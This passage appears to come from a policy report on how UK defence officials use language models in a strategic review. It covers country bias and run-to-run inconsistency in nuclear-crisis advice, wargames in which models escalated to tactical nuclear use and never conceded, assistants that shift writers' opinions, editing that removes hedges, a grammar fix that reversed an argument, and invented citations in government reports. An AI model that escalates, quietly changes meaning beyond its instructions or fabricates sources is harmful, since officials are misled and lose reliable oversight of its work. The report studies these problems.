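The advice also depended on which country it was for. When the only choice was between force and no force, three models recommended force to the United States and the UK more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. The pattern mostly held when the researchers kept only the scenarios that all five countries shared. In a British review, a model could push the UK towards force, and if an official asked it what Russia should do in the same position, its answer might be too mild to be useful for planning.

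An official can also change a model's recommendation by adding a middle option, even if the evidence stays the same. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when it had two options, but mostly recommended threatening force when that was available as a third. All the models were less likely to choose a large intervention when a smaller one was also listed.

All seven models are now old. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 scenarios about nuclear weapons. They asked every question five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected about 380,000 responses. In a crisis, the share of responses that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Both models are Chinese, so the developer's country was a poor guide to how aggressive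 the advice would be.

The models' advice again varied widely depending on which country was asking. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of responses to North Korea, 20% to Pakistan and 10% to the United States, the lowest of the nine countries. In the earlier benchmark, the United States was among the countries that models most often told to use force. The models, scenarios and options all changed between the two tests, so we can't tell what caused the reversal. Whatever the cause, a team can't correct for country bias with a rule of thumb taken from a published study.

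Some differences between countries may be sensible. A quarter of the responses to China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first, and a good human adviser would mention it too.

The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and at least four agreed on 67%. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This variation is compatible with a strong preference, since a model that picks one option 85% of the time will pick it five times in a row only 44% of the time (0.85⁵ = 0.44). An official who asks such a model once has a 15% chance of getting something other than its usual answer, and can't tell from that one answer whether this has happened. Jensen and colleagues did not put the questions to people, so human experts might be inconsistent too.

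In 25 scenarios where a state such as Japan, Ukraine or Iran asked whether to seek nuclear weapons, at least 99% of each model's answers were no. Many people would give the same advice, but the scenarios were meant to leave room for judgement, and real governments have sometimes decided to seek them. This looks much like the result from business strategy, and comparing one model with another would not have revealed it.

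### Simulated crises

Other researchers have let models make a series of decisions in an invented conflict. In the best-known early study, by Rivera and colleagues (2024), models ran countries that could trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all the models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most of the models occasionally did something violent or used nuclear weapons. In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive and easily swayed by how the scenario was framed.

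In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer contest with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents escalated an already extreme choice.

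These rates are far higher than in the nuclear benchmark, where models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of crisis responses. One likely reason is that Payne's models were competing in a contest that somebody had to win, whereas models in the benchmark gave a single piece of advice. The simulation is weak evidence about what a model would recommend in a review, but it does show that a model's restraint in one setting may not last in another. The wider research is also mixed. Hou and Lax (2026) review it in *Large Language Models and Defense Strategy* and conclude that models may turn to aggressive or biased answers when a situation is ambiguous, but Jensen and colleagues cite a wargame study in which AI did not necessarily lead to escalation.

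In Payne's study, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Strategic reviews often include deadlines, such as the year by which a rival could be ready to attack. A review team can remove the date from the prompt and check whether the model still recommends the same option.

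The models also never chose any of the eight actions, out of 30, that made a concession, even when they were losing. These actions ranged from a token gesture to complete surrender. Defence reviews often have to consider giving something up, such as an overseas base or a type of aircraft, and a model might leave those options out. Changing the wording of the question can help. When the nuclear benchmark let models reject the listed options and write their own, 14 of 24 responses on arms control did so, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

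### Political leanings and missing knowledge

A model's political leanings could also affect how it ranks options. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) measured how favourably popular models described a large number of political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Models from different parts of the world made different moral judgements, and so did the same model when it answered in different languages. American models also differed from one another on progressive values.

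The study's title is stronger than its evidence. A model built in China is trained on more Chinese text and must be acceptable to Chinese regulators and customers, so the views it expresses may match its creators' even if they did not deliberately instill them. For a review team, the pattern matters more than its cause, because a model that describes the people associated with a policy favorably may also describe the policy favorably, although the study did not test this.

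In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) argue that ignorance is a bigger danger to legislators than ideology. They gave six models the texts of 15 Romanian law proposals and asked for the official reasons behind each. Each model made five attempts per proposal, and another model scored the 450 answers from 1 to 5 for closeness to the real memorandum. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged about 4.6, while the three Meta models averaged between 3.8 and 4.0.

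The models did best on routine laws that put European Union directives into effect. They did worst on proposals that arose from local politics, such as one that reserved funds for a particular religious institution. For these, they gave plausible reasons that had little to do with the real ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to find the right kinds of argument but support them with wrong dates or invented article numbers. A busy reader could easily miss such errors in an otherwise competent text.

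The study leaves the question of ideology open because Lucau and Voicu asked the models to reconstruct somebody else's reasons. That task leaves little room for a model's own preferences, while ranking options leaves far more. The warning about local knowledge does apply directly to reviews. A model can compare two well-documented fighter aircraft from public sources, but it may have no information about why a particular shipyard can't recruit welders, and may give a believable reason anyway.

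### Whose model it is

If training shapes a model's advice, it matters who controls the training. Ten of eleven Cabinet Office tools rely on American models. The models' developers decide what they learn and can change a hosted model during a review, so the team may get different advice in March than in January. If the team records the exact version used for each piece of work, it can at least see when the model has changed.

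The American government has argued that a developer's influence over its model is a security risk. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military would use Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and that the company might impose "new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer answered that a government that distrusts a model can simply decline to buy it, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports.

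In September, the appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) says in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A month earlier, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

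The reasoning that a company could influence its model would apply to any developer that controls a model a government uses, though it does not establish that the company slanted any advice. A British ministry is in a weaker position than the Pentagon because the developers it relies on answer to another country's courts and regulators.

The US government can also cut off access to American models. According to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in July 2026 that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies. The committee cited US restrictions on the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 lasted twelve days, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026).

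A year-long review can go twelve days without its preferred model. Losing the model permanently would be more serious, because the team could no longer rerun its analysis if Parliament questioned the results. The ministry can avoid this by running a model on its own computers, where nobody else can withdraw or alter it. Such a model may be less capable than the best hosted ones, and it still has whatever preferences its developer's training gave it.

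CSIS recommends that agencies tailor models to their own strategic needs. Tailoring makes sense for routine work within a settled policy, but it is less suitable for a strategic review, because a model trained to follow current defence policy is a poor source of reasons to change it.

### Adding options without choosing between them

A model's preferences do less harm when it only adds options to the list than when it ranks them. An official can reject a bad suggestion in a minute, but a bad ranking can keep a good option from reaching a minister.

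*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) offers some support for dividing the work this way. The researchers tested models separately on choosing the best option from past results and on finding new options worth trying. They could improve the models' choices, but a simple statistical method still did better. The models did help when there were many possible options that could be described in words, because they could suggest suitable candidates. Newer models may be better at choosing, but a review rarely has past results that show whether a strategy works. Romasanta and colleagues also see a role for models in generating alternatives and finding blind spots.

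The officials should write their own list first, as they would with explanations or estimates. They can then ask for 20 more options and specify the kinds that people and models tend to avoid:

- one that spends nothing
- one that ends an existing commitment
- one that relies on an ally
- one that waits two years for better information

The prompt should include an instruction not to rank the options, and an official should shuffle them afterwards, since a model may put the options it rates highest at the top without being asked.

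Somebody then has to shorten the list, because a team can't cost 25 options properly. If officials ask the model to pick the best five, they have still delegated the choice to it. They should cut the list themselves against the terms of reference and write one line on why they dropped each option. If a minister later asks why nobody considered closing the base, they can point to the recorded reason.

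A model can also write the case for each remaining option, as long as every case is about the same length and an official checks the facts. Persuasive writing can shift readers' opinions, so having the model argue for all the options is safer than having it argue only for the one the team already prefers.

### The reorder-and-switch test

Some teams will still want the model to rank the options, and its ranking can be a helpful check on their own. Before they give it any weight, they can test what it depends on by changing things that shouldn't affect the answer and counting how often the recommendation changes. Jensen and colleagues recommend much of this for researchers, including repeated runs, shuffled options and different countries, and a review team can do it on a smaller scale.

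Suppose a model recommends spending £5 billion on drones instead of on ammunition or a larger reserve force. The team first asks the identical question 12 times, in a new conversation each time, to see how much the answer varies by itself. It then does 12 runs for each of these changes, putting everything else back as it was:

1. **Order.** Three options can appear in six orders, so the team runs each order twice.
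2. **Country names.** It replaces the UK and the rival with other countries, or with "Country A" and "Country B", and leaves the stated facts alone.
3. **Model.** It puts the original question to another company's model.
4. **Facts.** It rewrites the evidence so that a different option ought to win. Here, the ammunition would last four days and the army already has more drones than trained operators.

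The fourth change works the other way round from the rest, because this time the recommendation should change. It is the best protection against the kind of fixed preference that Romasanta and colleagues found, which can survive every other change on the list. These results are invented:

| What the team changed | Runs that did not recommend drones (out of 12) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| Order of the options | 3 |
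| Country names | 8 |
| Model | 4 |
| Facts, so that ammunition should win | 3 |

The first row, where nothing was changed, is the baseline. Changing the order produced one more different answer than the baseline, which could easily be chance. Changing the country names produced six more than the baseline, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in 20. Switching models made little difference, but that is weak reassurance because different models can make the same errors.

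The last row is the most damaging. The model recommended drones nine times out of 12 even when the evidence clearly pointed to ammunition, so its original recommendation probably depended little on the evidence. The team should ignore the ranking but can still use any good arguments that came with it.

The result for country names needs further checking because a country's name can convey relevant facts. The officials can ask the model why the country mattered. If it mentions a treaty, for example, they can check the treaty, add its terms to the prompt and rerun the question with "Country A" and "Country B" in place of the names. If the model recommends drones again, the recommendation rests on something they can verify and explain to a minister. If it doesn't, the name is affecting the answer in some other way, and they should give the ranking no weight.

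Jensen and colleagues do not say how much inconsistency is acceptable, so the team should set its own limit before it sees the results. Otherwise it will be tempted to excuse inconsistency in a model that agrees with it. The full test takes 60 runs, or about two hours by hand at two minutes each, and a short script is much faster. For a minor decision, it may be enough to reverse the list and ask again, then change one important fact and check whether the model's answer reflects the change.

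## Drafting the text

A language model can turn a review team's rough notes into clean prose in seconds, and officials already use models this way, judging by the Telegraph's count of AI-written Whitehall documents. This looks safe because the team settles its conclusions before drafting begins.

Drafting help from a language model can change a strategy in two ways. An official who reads the model's suggested sentences may come to agree with them. Or the new wording may change what the document claims or promises without changing the official's opinion. For example, replacing "we will explore a larger reserve force" with "we will build a larger reserve force" changes only one word but commits the government to far more spending.

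### How suggestions move the writer

Most later work builds on an experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others had an assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that it is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction.

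Their opinions also shifted, but by less. In a survey after the task, 45% of the people who wrote with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The two assistants shifted opinions by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions.

Laziness explains only part of the assistant's effect on what people wrote. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the posts of those who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences still tended to favor the assistant's position. Few people noticed the slant. The assistant's suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of those who already agreed with it and 30% of those who disagreed.

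In 2026, Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues extended this work to more contentious questions, such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. They tested over 2,500 people in two experiments, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale, including people who accepted none of them. About three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

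In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) investigated how this happens by replaying writing sessions to 19 people who had just used such an assistant and asking what they had been thinking. The participants often started judging a suggestion before they had worked out their own view, and then built on the suggestion. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text later. Logs from 1,291 sessions fit this account. A topic was much more likely to appear in the final essay if the assistant had suggested it, even after the researchers allowed for text that people had accepted directly.

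These results may not carry over fully to a strategic review. The researchers made their assistants one-sided on purpose. Jakesch and colleagues had to keep repeating the hidden instruction, because GPT-3 otherwise went along with writers who argued strongly for the opposite view. An ordinary model may therefore strengthen what an official already thinks more often than it changes the official's mind. A specialist with twenty years' experience also probably has firmer views about air defence than most people have about social media. On the other hand, the participants used the assistant once, for a few minutes, whereas an official may use one every day for months. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift they caused was probably temporary but did not test how long it lasted.

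Ordinary models favour some political views even when nobody tells them to. *IssueBench* (2025) is a set of about 2.5 million realistic writing requests on 212 political issues, used to measure which side models take. On a subset of 20 issues, the views in every model's writing were much closer to those of Democratic voters in the United States than to those of Republicans. Biases that aren't party political can also matter in a review. A model that favours fashionable strategies when it ranks options will presumably also favour them when it drafts.

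A shift of a fifth of a standard deviation in one official's opinion hardly matters. But if twelve officials draft twelve chapters with the same assistant, their opinions may all shift the same way, and discussing the chapters with each other won't correct that. Naaman told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts, which is the same precaution as sealing an estimate. A review team can also switch off the suggestions that appear as people type, since the experiments tested those.

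### How editing changes what a text claims

A model can change a text's meaning when editing it, even if a person wrote the first draft. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to give their opinions on political proposals as a rating, a list of reasons and a full paragraph. A model then wrote a paragraph from one of these, and each person edited it until it reflected their view. About 10,000 other people rated both paragraphs without knowing that AI had written either of them.

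On scales from 0 to 100, the model-assisted paragraphs made their writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. The writers had approved these paragraphs. They changed the model's paragraph only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways, and preferred it to their own 63% of the time.

Some of the changes were improvements, as readers found the assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. That is useful in a document that a minister has to read quickly, as long as somebody checks any information the model added. Across 20 scales, readers' impressions shifted by an average of 10.2 points when the model worked from bullet points, which an official in a hurry is more likely to provide, but by only about 5 or 6 when it revised a full paragraph.

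Röttger and colleagues tried several remedies. A pop-up warning that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme did not make people edit more. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position reduced the shift towards extremity from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. They cut the shift by more than half by having the model write several versions and automatically choosing the one that seemed closest to the writer's position. But people liked the chosen versions less, probably because they also sounded less confident and less clear.

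Firmer text is also more persuasive. In a follow-up with almost 8,000 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than unassisted ones. The advantage was 2.9 points for the paragraphs AI had changed most, with no clear advantage for those it had changed least.

The participants had little at stake, and officials may edit more carefully. The models also dated from mid-2025. But people whose professional reputation is at stake aren't always careful. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) examined reviews of research papers for a leading AI conference. The conference forbids reviewers to generate reviews with AI and shows reviewers' names to senior colleagues, yet a detector classed 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. These gave scores that averaged a full point higher than those in human-written reviews.

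Models can also make a text more neutral than its author intended. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a model. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among people who had the model write much of their essay than among those who wrote without AI. Participants chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may simply have cared less about the question.

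This result seems to conflict with the finding that assistance makes people sound more extreme, but the tasks differed. In Röttger's experiment, the models always received the writer's position, whereas people in the other experiment could ask for an essay without stating a position. An official who states a position will probably get back a stronger version of it, while one who pastes in a page of conflicting comments may get a compromise between them. Suppose the army expects a war to last for years and the air force expects it to last for weeks. Both could accept the sentence "The forces must prepare for conflicts of varying length", but it hides a disagreement that must be settled to decide how much ammunition to buy.

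Asking a model to correct only the grammar can also change a text's meaning. In one of Abdulhai's examples, a student had argued that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku, a small model told to correct only the grammar, deleted "perhaps" and made the essay say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed. The prompt also contained an expert's comments on the essay, which may have encouraged larger changes than a request without them would.

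### When every chapter sounds equally sure

Texts written with a language model's help become more alike. In the British experiment, readers' ratings varied less for assisted paragraphs than for unassisted ones on 22 of 29 measures. One reason is that the models changed weak texts most. Assistance raised apparent confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs had seemed unconfident, compared with 2.6 points for those who already seemed confident.

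Editing a strategic review with a language model can remove signs of how certain the experts are. A chapter on tank numbers may rest on decades of records, and one on weapons in space on a few educated guesses. When the experts write their own chapters, readers can tell from the hesitant tone of the second that its evidence is weaker. If a model edits both, they may sound about equally certain, and the minister needs another way to tell which to trust.

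Switching to another company's model may not restore the variety. Abdulhai and colleagues had models from three companies revise 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students' own revisions had changed the meaning slightly, in many directions. All three models changed it more, and in much the same direction, towards supporting the cars.

In the essay experiment on money and happiness, people who used a model only for information or advice fared better, writing essays about as varied as those of people who had no model. Careful writers may have been more likely to use the model this way, so this kind of use may not be what kept the essays varied. For the most important chapters, it is still a sensible default for the expert to write, the model to comment, and the expert to decide what to change.

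### One sentence through three edits

Suppose an intelligence expert tells the review team: "It is likely, with low confidence, that the rival will be able to fight for six months by 2030, based on one report about its shell factories." British intelligence analysts use "likely" to mean a chance of roughly 55% to 75%. "Low confidence" here means the evidence is so thin that one new report could change the estimate a lot.

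Three officials then ask a model to improve the text. The edits here are invented, but they match the kinds found in the experiments.

| Instruction | Result | What to compare with the original |
|---|---|---|
| "Shorten this." | "The rival will likely be able to fight for six months by 2030." | Confidence and evidence: "low confidence" and the single report have gone. |
| "Make this clearer for ministers." | "By 2030, the rival will be able to fight for six months." | Probability: a chance of about 65% has become a certainty. |
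| "Link this to our recommendation." | "Because the rival will be able to fight for six months by 2030, the UK must stockpile six months of ammunition." | Commitment: check who "must" do what, and whether anyone agreed to it. |

Each official asked for something reasonable, and each version looks like a small change from the one before. The third official, comparing only the last two versions, would see the new recommendation but not the missing "likely". Every version therefore needs to be compared with the expert's original sentence. The original might lead a minister to pay for a second source of information before buying the shells, but the final version would give them no reason to.

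The team can avoid most of this by listing the dozen or so judgements the review depends on and naming an expert for each. Before giving a passage to a model, an official replaces the sentence stating each judgement with a placeholder, such as "JUDGEMENT 7", and pastes the original back afterwards. The model can then improve the surrounding text without changing the judgements.

Some of these sentences will still need editing, because experts can write badly and hedge too much. Mandel and Barnes found that intelligence analysts' forecasts tended to be underconfident, so a firmer version is sometimes better, but the expert should decide whether to use it. As a final test, a colleague who hasn't seen the original can read the finished sentence and write down the probability it conveys. If the colleague writes 95% and the expert meant 65%, the sentence needs more work.

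### The comparison with drafting by committee

Committees can also make a document vaguer and remove its caveats. The UK review went through several drafts and then the write-round between departments. Officials who can't agree often settle on a phrase that each can read in their own way, and someone in a minister's office may delete "with low confidence" because it looks weak. A language model has no budget to defend and no minister to please, so it may do some of this less than a committee does.

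In Abdulhai's study, students and language models revised the same essay drafts after the same expert comments, so their editing can be compared directly. On a measure of how much the vocabulary changed, where 0 means not at all, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's averaged 0.48, and GPT-5-mini's changed the vocabulary nearly three times as much as the students' did. But the students were revising their own essays and knew what they had meant. Committee members edit other people's sentences, often with interests of their own, so human editing would probably compare less well with machine editing in a government department.

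Committees have one clear advantage over language models in drafting. When a Treasury official changes "will" to "aims to", the official means to weaken the promise, and another department can object. A model can make the same change while correcting a comma, without anyone having decided to weaken the promise or knowing there is something to object to.

A government could run a fairly small experiment to find out whether the usual rounds of comments or model editing distorts expert judgements more. It would collect 120 expert judgements, along with the probability and confidence each expert intended. Half, chosen at random, would go through the usual rounds of comments. The rest would go through rounds of model editing, with an official approving each version. People who had not seen the originals would then read the final sentences and write down the probability they thought each one expressed.

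The model would be worse than the committee if its sentences ended up further from the experts' figures. It would also be worse if both made errors of the same average size, but the model's all overstated certainty while the committee's roughly cancelled out. Suppose the committee dropped the confidence level from 30 of its 60 judgements and the model from 45 of its 60. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in 100. Archived drafts of reviews from before 2022 could also show how much certainty was added when people did all the editing.

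Until someone runs such a test, there is good evidence that models edit more heavily and more uniformly than authors do, but little evidence that they are worse than committees. Both are likely to edit a review, because committee members will use models too. The text will then go through more rounds of editing than before, and each round could remove a qualifier such as "likely".

### Invented references in official reports

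The best-documented drafting failures are references to publications that don't exist. In July 2025, the Australian employment department published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the department's system for enforcing the conditions attached to welfare payments. Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at Sydney University, told journalists that the report was "full of fabricated references" (Fortune, 2025). It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

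Deloitte (2025) explained the cause in a letter to the Australian finance department. After finishing the analysis, its team had used AI tools to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. The team had given the tools the complete list of sources. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Nobody on the team had asked for new evidence, so even a request to tidy footnotes can introduce false ones. The revised report discloses the use of AI, and the employment department told Accounting Times that the recommendations had not changed.

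The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had two such cases within three months. In September 2025, Radio-Canada found at least 15 invented citations in the Education Accord, a 418-page plan for the next ten years of schooling. One of them, for a nonexistent film called *Schoolyard Games*, also appears as a made-up example in a university style guide, according to the CBC report quoted in Price's *Canada* (2025).

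The Independent's *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal* reports that the education minister at the time denied that anyone had used AI to create the plan. After a change of government, the education department acknowledged that AI had generated the faulty references and hired a firm to check them all. The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* reports that the two professors who led the work could "only assume" the errors arose in government. The former minister maintained that the recommendations were unaffected.

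The Independent, a local news outlet, then found at least four false citations in a C$1.6 million health staffing plan, also by Deloitte. One was to a supposed study of the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers locally instead of overseas, CTV News reports. The plan was meant to answer a similar question, and it drew conclusions about cost-effectiveness from made-up papers, according to Fortune (2025). Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, and it stood by its recommendations.

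Fictitious sources in a draft national policy on AI set South Africa's government back by nearly a year. Cabinet approved the draft, the communications department published it on 10 April 2026, and the news outlet News24 discovered the fictitious sources, according to ITWeb. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) found that at least 10% of the academic references were invented. The department initially maintained that the substance was unaffected, African Insider reports, but on 26 April the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the whole policy. He called unchecked AI-generated citations the "most plausible explanation", according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). He later admitted that the bibliography had not been checked, and Whitehead (2026) quotes him in the title *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. The redraft is due before Cabinet by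 March 2027, according to van Rooyen's *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026).

In two American cases, people suspect AI but nobody has established that officials used it. The US health department's "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report of May 2025 cited studies that did not exist. After the news site NOTUS found them, the department corrected the citations but insisted that the substance was the same. In 2026, federal judge Christopher Cooper temporarily blocked the same department's new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Of seven articles cited in support, two appeared to be made up and three others were not in the journals named, according to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026). Cooper called such errors "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", which is an inference from the errors.

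Recommendations that lose their cited evidence need other support, so the usual defence that they still stand is weaker than it sounds. If the review team had other evidence, they can produce it. Otherwise, they chose the recommendations first and added the references for show.

Invented references may soon be rare. Deloitte's letter names GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both old models, and the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested in November that such references "may be a thing of the past". Citations of real publications that don't support the text will be harder to eliminate, and Cooper's ruling also criticised those. Public scandals also give a lopsided picture of drafting errors, because any reader can look up a paper's title but nobody outside the team can see when "likely" has been changed to "will".

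*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models in policymaking* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) advises officials to check whatever a model produces against the original sources. For references, this means opening each source and copying the supporting passage into a file beside the footnote. At five minutes each, one person can check a hundred footnotes in a little over a working day.

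Fourie and colleagues also recommend disclosing more about a model's role as it moves from improving the language to contributing to the substance. The principle is sensible but hard to apply, because a team that asks for help with the language may not notice when the model changes the substance. Deloitte's team thought it was formatting citations, and a model asked to fix a student's grammar reversed part of the argument. A team that keeps each instruction, with the text before and after, can check later which kind of help it received.

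## Checking the model's work

Ministries usually respond to concerns about language models as Luke Pollard did, by saying that people stay involved and remain responsible for the text. This makes a person accountable for errors but doesn't determine how many they will find, which varies greatly.

PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a test in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 American primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to correct them adequately. At best, about a third of the doctors stopped an error from reaching the patient.

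Human review can do far better. *For the record*, a survey of research on voice technology in healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition software. Reviewers who find so many mistakes have good reason to keep looking, and a misheard word tends to leave a sentence that doesn't make sense. A language model's errors are probably harder to catch, because they are usually rarer and read smoothly.

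### Following, missing and rejecting

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to follow wrong advice or to miss what the machine did not flag, and these two errors need different checks. A reviewer can catch a wrong cost in a model's summary by comparing the sentence with its source. To catch an omission, such as the missile batteries that fail in the cold, the reviewer has to start from the sources and look for what the summary leaves out.

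Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias, and both have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the automated systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to three deaths. The operators' organisation had made the automated settings normal practice. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

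Rejecting good advice from a model also damages a strategic review, but the damage is harder to notice than when officials accept bad advice. If a model correctly flags that two cost tables count the same ships, and an official dismisses this because the model got a date wrong last week, the double-counting goes to ministers. A team warned only about trusting machines too much will be prone to this mistake.

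### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022. Each person looked at an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and judged from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or enemy. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an answer that was right or wrong at random, and the person could keep or change their own answer. The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer.

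| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an estimated share of trials where the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all easy trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did. The first row understates the risk for both groups because about half the trials it counts had correct advice, so nobody could follow wrong advice in them. The second row better shows what happens when a machine makes a mistake.

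The third row needs more caution. Kahn and colleagues conclude from it that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice, and that West Point's training does nothing to change this. But their figure seems to include people who were already right and so had no reason to change their answer. Only about half the advice was correct, so if cadets had rejected good advice in 44% of all trials, they would have rejected almost nine in ten pieces of good advice. That is hard to believe, because they got 77% of the practice rounds right, and most of them would have agreed with the good advice before they saw it. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how common algorithm aversion is.

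The cadets' training, which includes courses on AI, may explain why they resisted bad advice better, although Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove this. The cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians got 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and people who can't tell the aircraft apart have little reason to keep their own answer when advised to change it. But the cadets still resisted bad advice better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

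Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions said the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when they said the testing was unfinished. The advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the cadets were relying on the description alone. Kahn and colleagues still count this as good judgement, which it would be in ordinary life. A supplier's assurance that its tool is thoroughly tested could have the same effect on officials, so it is safer to give them the tool's error rate on the review's own material.

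The experiment was quite different from a strategic review. An official has days rather than seconds to judge a twenty-page assessment, but the right answer isn't visible on the page. Cadets in their early twenties may also behave differently from senior officials. Because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice, the experiment did not test whether they would miss a problem the machine did not flag.

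### Who checks badly, and when

Horowitz and Kahn ran the original civilian experiment with 9,000 adults. Participants who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% among those with moderate knowledge and fell to 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. This is only modest evidence, because the figures include sensible changes made after good advice, and people who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways. Still, it suggests that a team shouldn't assume someone is qualified to check a chatbot's work because they have used one for six months.

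The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a favourable attitude to AI. If approving a paragraph takes one click but changing it means finding a PDF, filling in a comment box and emailing the author, reviewers will leave more errors uncorrected. The team can put the source passage next to each claim and make correcting a claim as easy as approving it.

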